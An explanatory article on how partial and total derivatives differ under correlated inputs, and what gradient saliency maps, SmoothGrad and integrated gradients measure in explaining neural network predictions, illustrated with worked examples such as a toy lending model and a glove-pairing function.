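# Partial derivatives, path integrals and correlated inputs in explanations of neural networks

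## What does a partial derivative hold fixed, and what does a total derivative let move?

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, called features, into an output. The features might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for the label "cat". Or they might be a loan applicant's income and debts, and the output a credit rating. A network can contain millions or billions of weights, so reading its formula rarely helps anyone understand why an input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed explanations that assign a number to each feature. Many of these use calculus, starting from the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes a little. The simplest, a saliency map, is a list of these rates.

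"When the feature changes a little" doesn't specify what the other features do in the meantime. In real data, they usually change too. Neighbouring pixels brighten together, and people with higher incomes often carry larger debts. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), inputs are usually highly correlated in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, while a total derivative includes the effect of other features changing with it. The two can differ in both size and sign.

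### Partial derivatives, the gradient and the chain rule

*The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) describes the basic unit of a network, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. Many such units make a layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last one produces the output. A network of any depth is therefore a single function f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) of its features.

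The partial derivative of f with respect to x₁, written ∂f/∂x₁, is the rate of change of the output when x₁ changes and every other feature stays fixed. We find it by adding a small amount h to x₁ only, dividing the change in the output by h, and letting h shrink towards zero. When working from a formula, this means treating the other variables as constants. Parr and Howard use the example f(x, y) = 3x²y. Holding y constant gives ∂f/∂x = 6xy, and holding x constant gives ∂f/∂y = 3x². At the point (1, 2) these are 12 and 3. The vector of all the partial derivatives, here (12, 3), is the gradient.

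The gradient also gives the rate of change along any slanted direction. If the features move in the proportions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, then for a smooth function the output changes at the rate

v₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + v₂ ∂f/∂x₂ + … + vₙ ∂f/∂xₙ.

This is the directional derivative. (Many textbooks first scale the direction to length 1. Without the scaling, a direction with v₁ = 1 gives the change in output per unit of x₁, which is more useful here.) If x and y rise by equal amounts from (1, 2), 3x²y rises at the rate 12 + 3 = 15. A partial derivative is the special case in which all the proportions but one are zero. So the gradient is enough to work out what happens when features move together, provided that someone supplies the direction, which the gradient does not contain.

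The remaining tool is the chain rule. Take Parr and Howard's example y = x + x², and give the squared part its own name, u = x², so that y = x + u. Differentiate with respect to x while treating u as a constant, and the answer is 1. That is wrong as a description of y, because u cannot stay constant when x moves. The correct calculation adds the indirect route:

dy/dx = ∂y/∂x + (∂y/∂u)(du/dx) = 1 + 2x.

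At x = 1, the total derivative is 3. Raising x from 1 to 2 takes y from 2 to 6. This rise of 4 is more than 3 because the curve steepens as x increases. If u were held fixed, y would rise by 1.

Deep learning software applies this rule by working backwards from the output through the layers, which yields the derivatives for all the features in a single pass. The hidden units correspond to u. They all respond when a pixel changes, and the chain rule adds up the effects along every route from that pixel to the output. A network's gradient therefore accounts for changes in the hidden units while holding the other pixels fixed. The computation uses only the weights and one input, so it cannot reflect that two pixels usually brighten together.

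### When one feature is a function of another

An exercise from MIT's multivariable calculus course shows how much partial and total derivatives can differ. In *Non-Independent Variables*, Poonen (2013) takes f(x, y) = xy and restricts (x, y) to the line 2x + y = 7. The task is to find how fast f changes with x at the point (3, 1).

On the line 2x + y = 7, the derivative of f = xy with respect to x at (3, 1) is −5. Poonen finds this in two ways. The first substitutes y = 7 − 2x to get f = 7x − 2x², whose derivative, 7 − 4x, is −5 at x = 3. The second uses differentials, which track small changes in all the variables at once. In general, df = y dx + x dy. On the line, 2 dx + dy = 0, so dy = −2 dx and df = (y − 2x) dx. At (3, 1) the coefficient is again −5. The partial derivative of xy with respect to x is y, which equals 1 at this point. It differs from −5 because it holds y fixed, while on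 the line y falls by 2 whenever x rises by 1.

A small step along the line confirms this. When x moves from 3 to 3.1, y drops to 0.8, so the product falls from 3 to 2.48. If y had stayed at 1, the product would have risen to 3.1. The gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 3) and the direction along the line is (1, −2), so the directional derivative is 1 − 6 = −5. The tempting answer used the correct gradient with the direction (1, 0), which leaves the line.

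When a constraint links three variables, the derivative with respect to x at a given point depends on which other variable is held fixed. Poonen considers f = x + y + x²z on the surface xyz = 6, at the point (1, 2, 3). If x moves and y stays fixed, z must change to stay on the surface, and f changes at the rate 4. If z stays fixed instead, y must change, and the rate is 5. Ignoring the surface and holding both y and z fixed gives 7. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Non-independent Variables* uses a bowl, z = x² + y², and differentiates the squared distance from its bottom with respect to x. At the point (1, 0, 1), holding y fixed means climbing the wall, and the squared distance grows at the rate 6. Holding z fixed means moving around the bowl at constant height, and the rate is 0.

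This problem comes up constantly in thermodynamics, because a law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, so none of them can change alone. The usual remedy is a subscript that names the variable held constant. Poonen calls the notation meaningless without it. In (∂f/∂x)_y, x varies while y stays constant. (∂f/∂x)_z holds z constant instead, and Oregon State University teaches as a general rule that partial derivatives holding different variables constant are different derivatives.

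That verdict seems to apply only in part to a neural network, because the network's function has a different domain. No gas has a pressure, volume and temperature that break the gas law, so a function of the state of the gas has no value for such a combination. A network returns an output even for combinations of inputs that never occur in reality. MIT OpenCourseWare calls partial derivatives "formal" when they are calculated as if the variables were independent. A differentiable network always has these derivatives, but what they describe is less certain. Suppose a network that predicts house prices receives the floor area in both square metres and square feet. It has a partial derivative for each, although no house can grow in one unit and not in the other.

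Published work has also confused the two derivatives. *Effect of indirect dependencies on "A mutual information minimization approach"* (2009) corrects a published gradient for a system that separates mixed signals. The earlier formula used a partial derivative where it needed a total one, because the system's outputs depend on its weights. The chain rule also gives the total derivative when a network's inputs depend on each other. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) applies it to a climate model that takes in sea surface temperatures and the day of the year. It takes the partial derivative with respect to temperature and adds the partial derivative with respect to the day, multiplied by the rate at which the day changes with temperature.

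Some of the confusion arises because "total derivative" has two meanings. In many mathematics texts, it is the best linear approximation to f near a point, the rule that turns any small movement of all the features into a change in output. For a function with one output, it contains the same numbers as the gradient. The other meaning, common in economics and physics, is the rate of change with respect to one variable when the others change with it by a stated rule, like the −5 in Poonen's exercise. Only this second meaning bears on correlated inputs, and the term is used in that sense from here on. The symbols are not a reliable guide, because some references write a total derivative with the curved ∂ and others with a plain d, as Parr and Howard point out.

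### When features are only correlated

Income does not determine debt exactly, as x determines y in Poonen's exercise. Two people with the same income can owe very different amounts, so data can show at most how much more people owe on average when they earn more. With correlated features, the rule for how the other features change with xⱼ is therefore an average, and the total derivative becomes the slope of the conditional expectation E[f | xⱼ], the average output over all cases that share a given value of feature xⱼ. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls a graph of this average against the feature an M plot.

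A model small enough to work out by hand makes the difference concrete:

f = 2x₁ − x₂

In a hypothetical lender's scoring model, x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, so both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8. The applicant whose score needs explaining is at (1, 1), with income and debt both one standard deviation above average, and receives a score of 1. The average applicant, at (0, 0), receives a score of 0.

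The partial derivatives are 2 for income and −1 for debt, at every point. For the total derivatives one needs the average debt at each income. Angrist (2014), in *Regression Recap*, gives the standard formula for the slope of a line fitted to two variables: their covariance divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Here that is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, whichever feature is on the horizontal axis. So applicants with one more unit of income have, on average, 0.8 more units of debt, and the other way round. Hence:

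- for income, 2 + (−1)(0.8) = 1.2
- for debt, −1 + (2)(0.8) = 0.6

The derivative with respect to debt has changed sign. The model subtracts debt, but applicants with more debt get higher scores on average because they also tend to have more income. An applicant with one more unit of debt typically has 0.8 more units of income, which adds 1.6 to the score, while the debt subtracts 1, for a net increase of 0.6.

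Economists call this omitted variable bias. When a regression leaves out a relevant variable, the coefficient on the included variable equals its coefficient in the full regression plus a share of the missing variable's coefficient. In one of Angrist's tables, covering 2,434 American men, an extra year of schooling goes with a rise of 0.132 in log wages when schooling is the only explanatory variable. The rise is 0.087 when age, parents' schooling, race, region and a test score are held constant.

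Lamboni (2023), in *Derivative Formulas and Gradient of Functions with Non-Independent Variables*, derives the same kind of total derivative in a different way. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, Lamboni writes x₂ = ρx₁ + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is random variation independent of x₁. With ρ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6Z. If x₁ changes while Z stays fixed, the applicant keeps whatever made their debt unusual for their income, and debt changes by 0.8 for each unit of income. A matching equation gives x₁ in terms of x₂. Using both equations is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, which turns the gradient (2, −1) into (1.2, 0.6).

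Two equations are needed because a correlation cannot be inverted like an exact rule. If debt were exactly 0.8 times income, income would be 1.25 times debt, and the total derivative for debt would be −1 + 2(1.25) = 1.5. With a correlation, large debts partly reflect high incomes and partly reflect other things, so the people who owe most have incomes that are, on average, less extreme than their debts. The slope of income on debt is also 0.8, so the total derivative for debt is −1 + 2(0.8) = 0.6. Lamboni shows that inverting a weak correlation gives a factor, 1/ρ, that grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, although total derivatives should equal partial derivatives when features are unrelated.

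These calculations agree partly because the model is simple. A correlation determines only the best straight-line prediction of one feature from another, and *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, distinguishes that line from the conditional expectation. The two coincide when the features are jointly normal. In other data, average debt might rise steeply at low incomes and level off at high ones, and the total derivative would then vary with income.

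"The total derivative under correlation" can mean a rate for one case or an average over many. The two are the same only in simple models such as 2x₁ − x₂, and they differ when the model has an interaction. Apley discusses f = x₁x₂ with normal features. If the correlation is again 0.8, the average output at a given x₁ is 0.8x₁², whose slope at x₁ = 1 is 1.6 for every case, whatever its x₂. Lamboni's derivative is specific to a single case. It is x₂ + 0.8x₁, which equals 1.8 at (1, 1) and −0.2 at (1, −1). Its average over the cases with x₁ = 1 is also 1.6.

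Apley thinks the slope of the conditional expectation is a poor measure of what a feature does in a model. In one simulation, Apley drew 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, generated responses from x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree to them. The M plots for the two features were almost alike, each blending the two effects, although the true effect is linear for x₁ and quadratic for x₂. Apley's alternative averages the partial derivative over the cases near each value of the feature, which recovers 2 and −1 for the lender's model. Lamboni recommends derivatives that include the dependence between inputs, but warns that the change they measure may be partly due to the other variables. The two therefore agree more about the facts than their recommendations suggest, and both give reason not to read 1.2 as the effect of income alone.

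*Average Effects and Heterogeneity Bias*, another econometrics text, explains that the slope of a conditional expectation compares different populations, those at one value of a variable and those at a slightly higher value. The slope combines the variable's average effect with a shift in who is being compared. For income in the lender's model, the effect is 2 and the shift is −0.8, which gives a slope of 1.2. That slope is a difference between groups of applicants, not a change that happened to any one applicant.

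A partial derivative holds fixed only the model's other inputs. In a wage model built on education, experience, race and gender, *Conditional Expectation and Projection* notes, the derivative for education does not hold ability constant, because ability is not in the model. If we remove debt from the lender's data and fit a new model to the old scores, the partial derivative for income becomes 1.2.

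We cannot tell from the figure of 0.8 which feature would respond if someone changed the other. Lamboni's two equations, debt from income and income from debt, describe the same data equally well. A pay rise may lead people to borrow more, in which case a one-unit rise in income would lift the score by about 1.2. But paying off a loan probably leaves salary unchanged, so the score would change at the rate −1 per unit of debt, not 0.6. The same correlation would also appear if age raised both income and debt without either affecting the other.

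## What does a gradient saliency map measure?

For the lender's applicant, the gradient is 2 for income and −1 for debt. A saliency map consists of these numbers, often with the minus signs removed. The map for a photograph has one number per pixel, so software can display it as a second picture in which bright spots mark large derivatives.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions. Most methods at the time ranked features by their usefulness across a whole dataset, which reveals little about any one case. The paper's "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class's predicted probability with respect to the input features. A positive entry means that a slight increase in the feature would raise the probability, and an entry larger in absolute value means a stronger effect.

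Their most realistic test concerned drug safety. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, describing each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had mostly negative ones. The gradients also picked up an exception. Epoxides tend to make molecules mutagenic, but steroids are immune to this effect, and the gradient for epoxide was just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it. The application suits a derivative well, because a chemist looking for a safer drug wants to know what a small change to the molecule would do. (The fit isn't perfect. Counts change in whole steps, and altering a molecule may change several of them.)

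*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep networks that classify photographs. Its argument starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of pixels, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score. Pixels with large derivatives therefore need the smallest change to shift the score by a given amount.

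Simonyan and colleagues also expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object in the picture, which doesn't follow from the definition of the map and needs evidence. They used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from labelled locations. So the maps carry information about where an object is, even though the network had learned only from image labels. But a map can highlight the right object without correctly showing which parts of it the network used.

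### One forward pass and one backward pass

Computing the map takes little compute. A forward pass runs the image through the network and records the value of every hidden unit. A backward pass starts from the class score and works back to the pixels, multiplying by the weights along the way. If a unit's total input was negative, the unit output zero and a small change would not affect it, so the backward pass multiplies by zero there. The result is one derivative per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image, of which Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. Training uses the same two passes to find how the error changes with the weights. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the derivatives here are instead with respect to the input, while the weights stay fixed.

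Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write each partial derivative as a sum over every route from the feature to the output. Suppose the lender's model has two hidden units, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − 2x₂, and adds them to get the score. To keep the arithmetic simple, these units have no cut-off at zero. The score is still 2x₁ − x₂. The slope for income (x₁) is 1 through a and 1 through b, which adds up to 2. For debt (x₂), the slopes are 1 and −2, which add up to −1.

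Both hidden units respond when income changes, but debt stays fixed, so the gradient is a total derivative through the network's layers and a partial derivative across its inputs. If the correlation between income and debt were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the total derivatives from the previous section would change from 1.2 and 0.6 to 2.8 and −2.6, but the saliency map would stay at 2 and −1.

Taking absolute values also loses information. The lender's map becomes 2 and 1, which no longer shows that debt lowers the score. For photographs, there is some reason to accept this loss. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones. The sign doesn't help to find the ball in either case.

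### Sensitivity and contribution

The importance of a feature can mean sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the feature would change the output, or contribution, which is how much of the present output is due to the feature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. One returns 1.05 dollars for every dollar put in and the other returns 10. These returns are the derivatives, and someone deciding where to put the next dollar should use them and choose the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the model is only a weighted sum.

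The contributions in this example come from multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature. This is the method called gradient times input:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature changes the units from points of score per unit of the feature to points of score. For the applicant at (1, 1), the products are 2 and −1, the same as the gradient, because both features equal 1. Another applicant, with income at 0.5 and debt at 2, has the same gradient but products of 1 and −2. These add up to the score of −1, and debt now has the larger product in absolute value.

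The product of gradient and input depends on where zero lies on each input's scale. The lender sets zero at the average applicant, so for someone with average debt, debt contributes zero. If debt were measured in dollars, zero would mean owing nothing, and the same person's debt would contribute a negative amount. In images, zero often means black. Smilkov and colleagues note that gradient times input will then never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They also warn that some of the extra sharpness in the method's pictures may come from the photograph, since an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

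*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can always satisfy both completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output being explained, and the paper's condition for local importance. These two conditions are one way to make the two questions precise.

### When an important feature has a gradient of zero

Sensitivity and contribution differ most where a function has levelled off. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give the smallest possible example, a network with one input and one hidden unit:

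f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A model with a single input x can compute f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x increases from 0 to 1, the output rises with it from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input has zero saliency even though it caused the entire rise in the output. Zero is the correct measure of sensitivity here, because moving x from 2 to 2.1 or 1.9 doesn't change the output.

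Gradient times input doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is still 0. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any attribution that satisfies completeness and two other common requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder. In this example, with a baseline of 0, completeness demands an attribution of 1, so the remainder would have to supply all of it. (Rounding off the corner at x = 1 makes the function smooth and leaves the arithmetic at x = 2 unchanged.)

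Large networks level off in the same way. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to their normal intensity and recorded a network's output for the top class. The output flattened for every photograph, and for most of them by about a fifth of full brightness. The class scores flattened too, so the cause is not only the network's last step, which converts those scores into probabilities and must flatten as a probability approaches 1. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that gradients shrink once a network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the boundary between classes. If so, saliency maps will be least informative about contribution for the network's most confident predictions.

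They also examined a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is good evidence that the network didn't need those pixels to recognise the camera. It is weaker evidence that the gradient fails to measure sensitivity, because blacking out a region changes many pixels by a large amount at once. The map may also have been misleading, because all the derivatives were close to zero near the original photograph, and a map of relative sizes has bright spots however small the derivatives are.

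*Null importance* (2026) later found the same thing on a simpler task, where saliency maps for correctly classified handwritten digits are close to zero because the gradients vanish.

Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed a related case, in which the input is at a peak of the predicted probability. The gradient is zero there too, but moving in either direction lowers the probability. Second derivatives can then identify the feature that matters, but they don't give it a sign. Where the function is flat, the second derivatives are also zero, so learning more requires examining the function elsewhere. Integrated gradients does this by integrating derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input.

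### Averaging out the noise

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over very short distances, since training rewards correct answers and gives a network no reason to have smooth derivatives. To check, they shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

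SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n

Here ∇f is the gradient and each εₖ is a separate draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 draws.

Averaging the gradients gives the same answer as averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient, so SmoothGrad measures the sensitivity of a blurred version of the model. For the lender's model, which has the same gradient everywhere, it returns 2 and −1 again. For the levelled-off function at x = 2, the answer depends on the noise. With σ = 0.5, about 2.3% of the draws land below 1, where the slope is 1, so the result is 0.023. With σ = 1, it is 0.16. Both are far from the contribution of 1. SmoothGrad also draws the noise for each feature independently, so it doesn't make income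 and debt move together.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but they had no known right answer to compare the maps with. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide something true. The same problem arises in *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, where a network labels a photograph of a dog and a book "greyhound". The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both highlight the dog and some areas around the book, but nobody knows whether the network used the book.

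### Do large gradients find the important features?

Gradients measure sensitivity by definition. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) tested empirically whether gradients also find the features to which a prediction should be attributed, and found that they do not necessarily do so. Sensitivity and importance can therefore differ in practice, though this result does not establish how often.

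A gradient saliency map may measure different things depending on how the network was trained. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* reports tests on four image benchmarks and a dataset of digits built so that the informative features are known in advance. The gradients of ordinary networks could fail badly to highlight the features that distinguish the classes, but those of adversarially robust networks, which are trained to withstand small input changes meant to mislead them, did highlight these features.

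Researchers still use plain gradients, and some now label them more carefully. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) applies them to networks that predict how long a patient will survive, and computes a derivative at each point in time to show how a feature's influence changes. It classes plain gradients and SmoothGrad as "output-sensitivity" methods, which do not produce attributions in the usual sense. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which uses neural networks in pure mathematics, reports saliency separately from measures of how much the network relies on a feature, and warns that the two often pick out different features.

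Others still blur the distinction. Connectome Interpreter's software tutorial *Saliency* uses gradients in models of the fruit fly's brain to find which parts of a stimulus mattered most. That is a question about contribution, and answering it requires multiplying the gradient by the stimulus strength, even in a linear model.

### When the map is the right answer

A saliency map correctly predicts the effect of a small change to one feature when all the others stay fixed. How small the change must be depends on the network. If all the units are ReLUs, the function is made of linear pieces, and the prediction is exact until some hidden unit switches on or off. In the example where the output levels off, the derivative at x = 0.5 is 1, which correctly predicts that increasing x by 0.25 will raise the output by 0.25. For an increase of 1.5, it predicts a rise of 1.5, but the output can rise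 by only 0.5.

Whether the other features stay fixed when one changes depends on what causes the change. Someone editing an image file can alter one pixel and leave its neighbours alone. An attacker trying to fool a classifier can do the same, and Ancona and colleagues name such attacks as a practical use of local sensitivity. The attacker usually changes many pixels at once but chooses how much to change each one, so the gradient is enough to calculate the effect of a small step.

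For the lender's applicant, the map correctly describes the effect of paying off a loan while salary stays the same. If a pay rise leads to new borrowing, both features change, and the partial derivative for income does not describe their combined effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient methods reveal causal effects only under assumptions, rarely stated in studies, about how the data were generated.

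## What does integrating gradients along a path add?

When a network's output has levelled off, the informative derivatives are at earlier points, where the output was still climbing. A path attribution adds up these derivatives as the features move gradually from their values in a reference input, the baseline, to their actual values. It credits each feature with the changes in output that its own movement causes.

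### Dividing a change among the features

Write the path as γ(t), where t runs from 0 to 1, γ(0) is the baseline x′ and γ(1) is the input x. At each moment feature i moves at the speed γᵢ′(t), so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

d f(γ(t))/dt = (∂f/∂x₁) γ₁′(t) + … + (∂f/∂xₙ) γₙ′(t).

This is a total derivative in which the path supplies the rule for how the features move together. Each term on the right is one feature's partial derivative times its speed. Integrating a single term over the whole path gives that feature's attribution:

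Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. It holds because the sum of the attributions is the integral of the output's rate of change along the path, which equals f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Mathematicians call this equality between the integral and the difference in outputs the gradient theorem.

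Integrating the slope of the levelled-off function from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full rise. In the lender's model, the slope is 2 for income and −1 for debt everywhere, so every path from the average applicant at (0, 0) to the applicant at (1, 1) gives attributions of 2 and −1, which add up to the score of 1.

The completeness proof needs some care with real networks, because a ReLU has a corner where no derivative exists. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, assumed only that the network is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 rather than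 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, which include common networks, as long as the derivatives exist at almost every point of the path. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails this last condition on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because it has a crease where x₁ = x₂. It has no partial derivatives anywhere on that line, so the attribution along it doesn't exist.

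### How the path affects the split

The choice of path makes no difference for the lender's model, but it does when features interact. Suppose a shop sells 5 machines at 1,000 dollars each. Its revenue is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the number of machines and x₂ is the price, and the baseline is (0, 0). The attributions divide the 5,000 dollars of revenue between the two features.

On a straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 1000), the features at time t are 5t and 1000t. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 1000t, and x₁ increases at a rate of 5, so its attribution is the integral of 5000t from 0 to 1, which is 2,500. For x₂, the derivative is 5t and the rate is 1000, so its attribution is also 2,500.

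If the features change one at a time, the one that changes last is attributed all the revenue. When the number of machines (x₁) rises to five first, revenue stays at zero because the price is still zero, so x₁ is attributed nothing. The price (x₂) then rises to 1,000, and x₂ is attributed all 5,000. In the opposite order, x₁ is attributed all 5,000.

Lerma and Lucas give a geometric picture of the product. If we draw the path with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. Together, the two areas always fill the rectangle, whose area here is 5,000. A path can divide the rectangle in any proportion even if neither feature reverses direction, so completeness fixes only the sum of the two attributions.

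### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues named integrated gradients uses the straight line. All the features then move at constant speeds, and the general formula becomes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In words, a feature's attribution is its distance from the baseline times its average partial derivative along the line. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

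IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend using more points if the attributions don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires. For the shop's revenue, 20 points give each feature 2,625, for a total of 5,250, which is 5% too high. With 300 points, each feature gets about 2,508.

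Some of Sundararajan and colleagues' applications make a good practical case for the method. In a network that sorts questions by answer type, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question, an accident of the training data. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. They could confirm the flaw by inspecting the network, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the attributions.

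Integrating along a path does not solve every problem with flat regions. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the parts of the path where the output barely changes contribute disproportionately to the result. By completeness, the attributions from such a part must sum to nearly zero, but individual attributions can still be large, some positive and others negative. They propose a variant that mainly counts gradients from the part of the path where the output is still changing.

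### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by listing properties, or axioms, that any attribution should have. They had looked for an empirical test first. Every test they could think of left it unclear whether a strange result came from altering the data, from the model or from the attribution method. Besides completeness, the properties are:

- Sensitivity: if the baseline and the input differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Completeness implies this, because a single feature must then account for the whole change.
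- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, they get equal attributions.

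The plain gradient fails sensitivity on the levelled-off function. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass that test but fail implementation invariance. Both work backwards through a network using slopes over finite steps, for which the chain rule does not hold. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that both compute max(x₁ − 1 − x₂, 0) for positive features, one subtracting the 1 before a ReLU and the other after it. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each of the older methods gives the two networks different attributions. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

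*Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that three of these properties, completeness, dummy and linearity, leave only one possible answer for a linear model, namely each slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. Any method with these three properties therefore gives 2 and −1 for the lender's applicant. For a curved model, under a further continuity condition, such methods can disagree more as the curvature increases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who wrote the paper, regard this restriction as a fault in the properties and would keep only linearity. If every such method stays close to gradient times input, it may share that method's weaknesses, such as a tendency to trace edges in photographs.

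### Is the straight line the only choice?

The axioms come from economics, where the function is the cost of a joint project, the features are the participants' demands and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost. Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for its uniqueness in two steps, both of which need correction. First, they cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman and stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Second, they claimed to prove that, among path methods, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry.

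One gap in the first step is that an average over several paths also has the four properties, as the same paper notes. The best-known average is the Shapley–Shubik method, which moves the features one at a time from baseline to input, in every possible order, and averages the results. It happens to agree with the straight line for the shop's revenue, but not for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, which could be the number of pairs in a pile of x₁ left gloves and x₂ right gloves.

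With one left glove and three right gloves, the straight line runs through (t, 3t). There are always fewer left gloves than right, so x₁ gets the full attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If the features change one at a time, changing the first has no effect and the second gets the full attribution. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

| Function and input, from (0, 0) | Straight line | x₁ moves first | x₂ moves first | Average of the two orders |
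|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| x₁x₂ at (5, 1000) | 2500, 2500 | 0, 5000 | 5000, 0 | 2500, 2500 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right. Another left glove would make another pair and another right glove would not, which favours attributions of 1 and 0. But without any right gloves there would be no pairs, which favours equal shares. Their practical argument for the straight line, that it takes less computation, is stronger. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and so 10,000! orders, and a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network.

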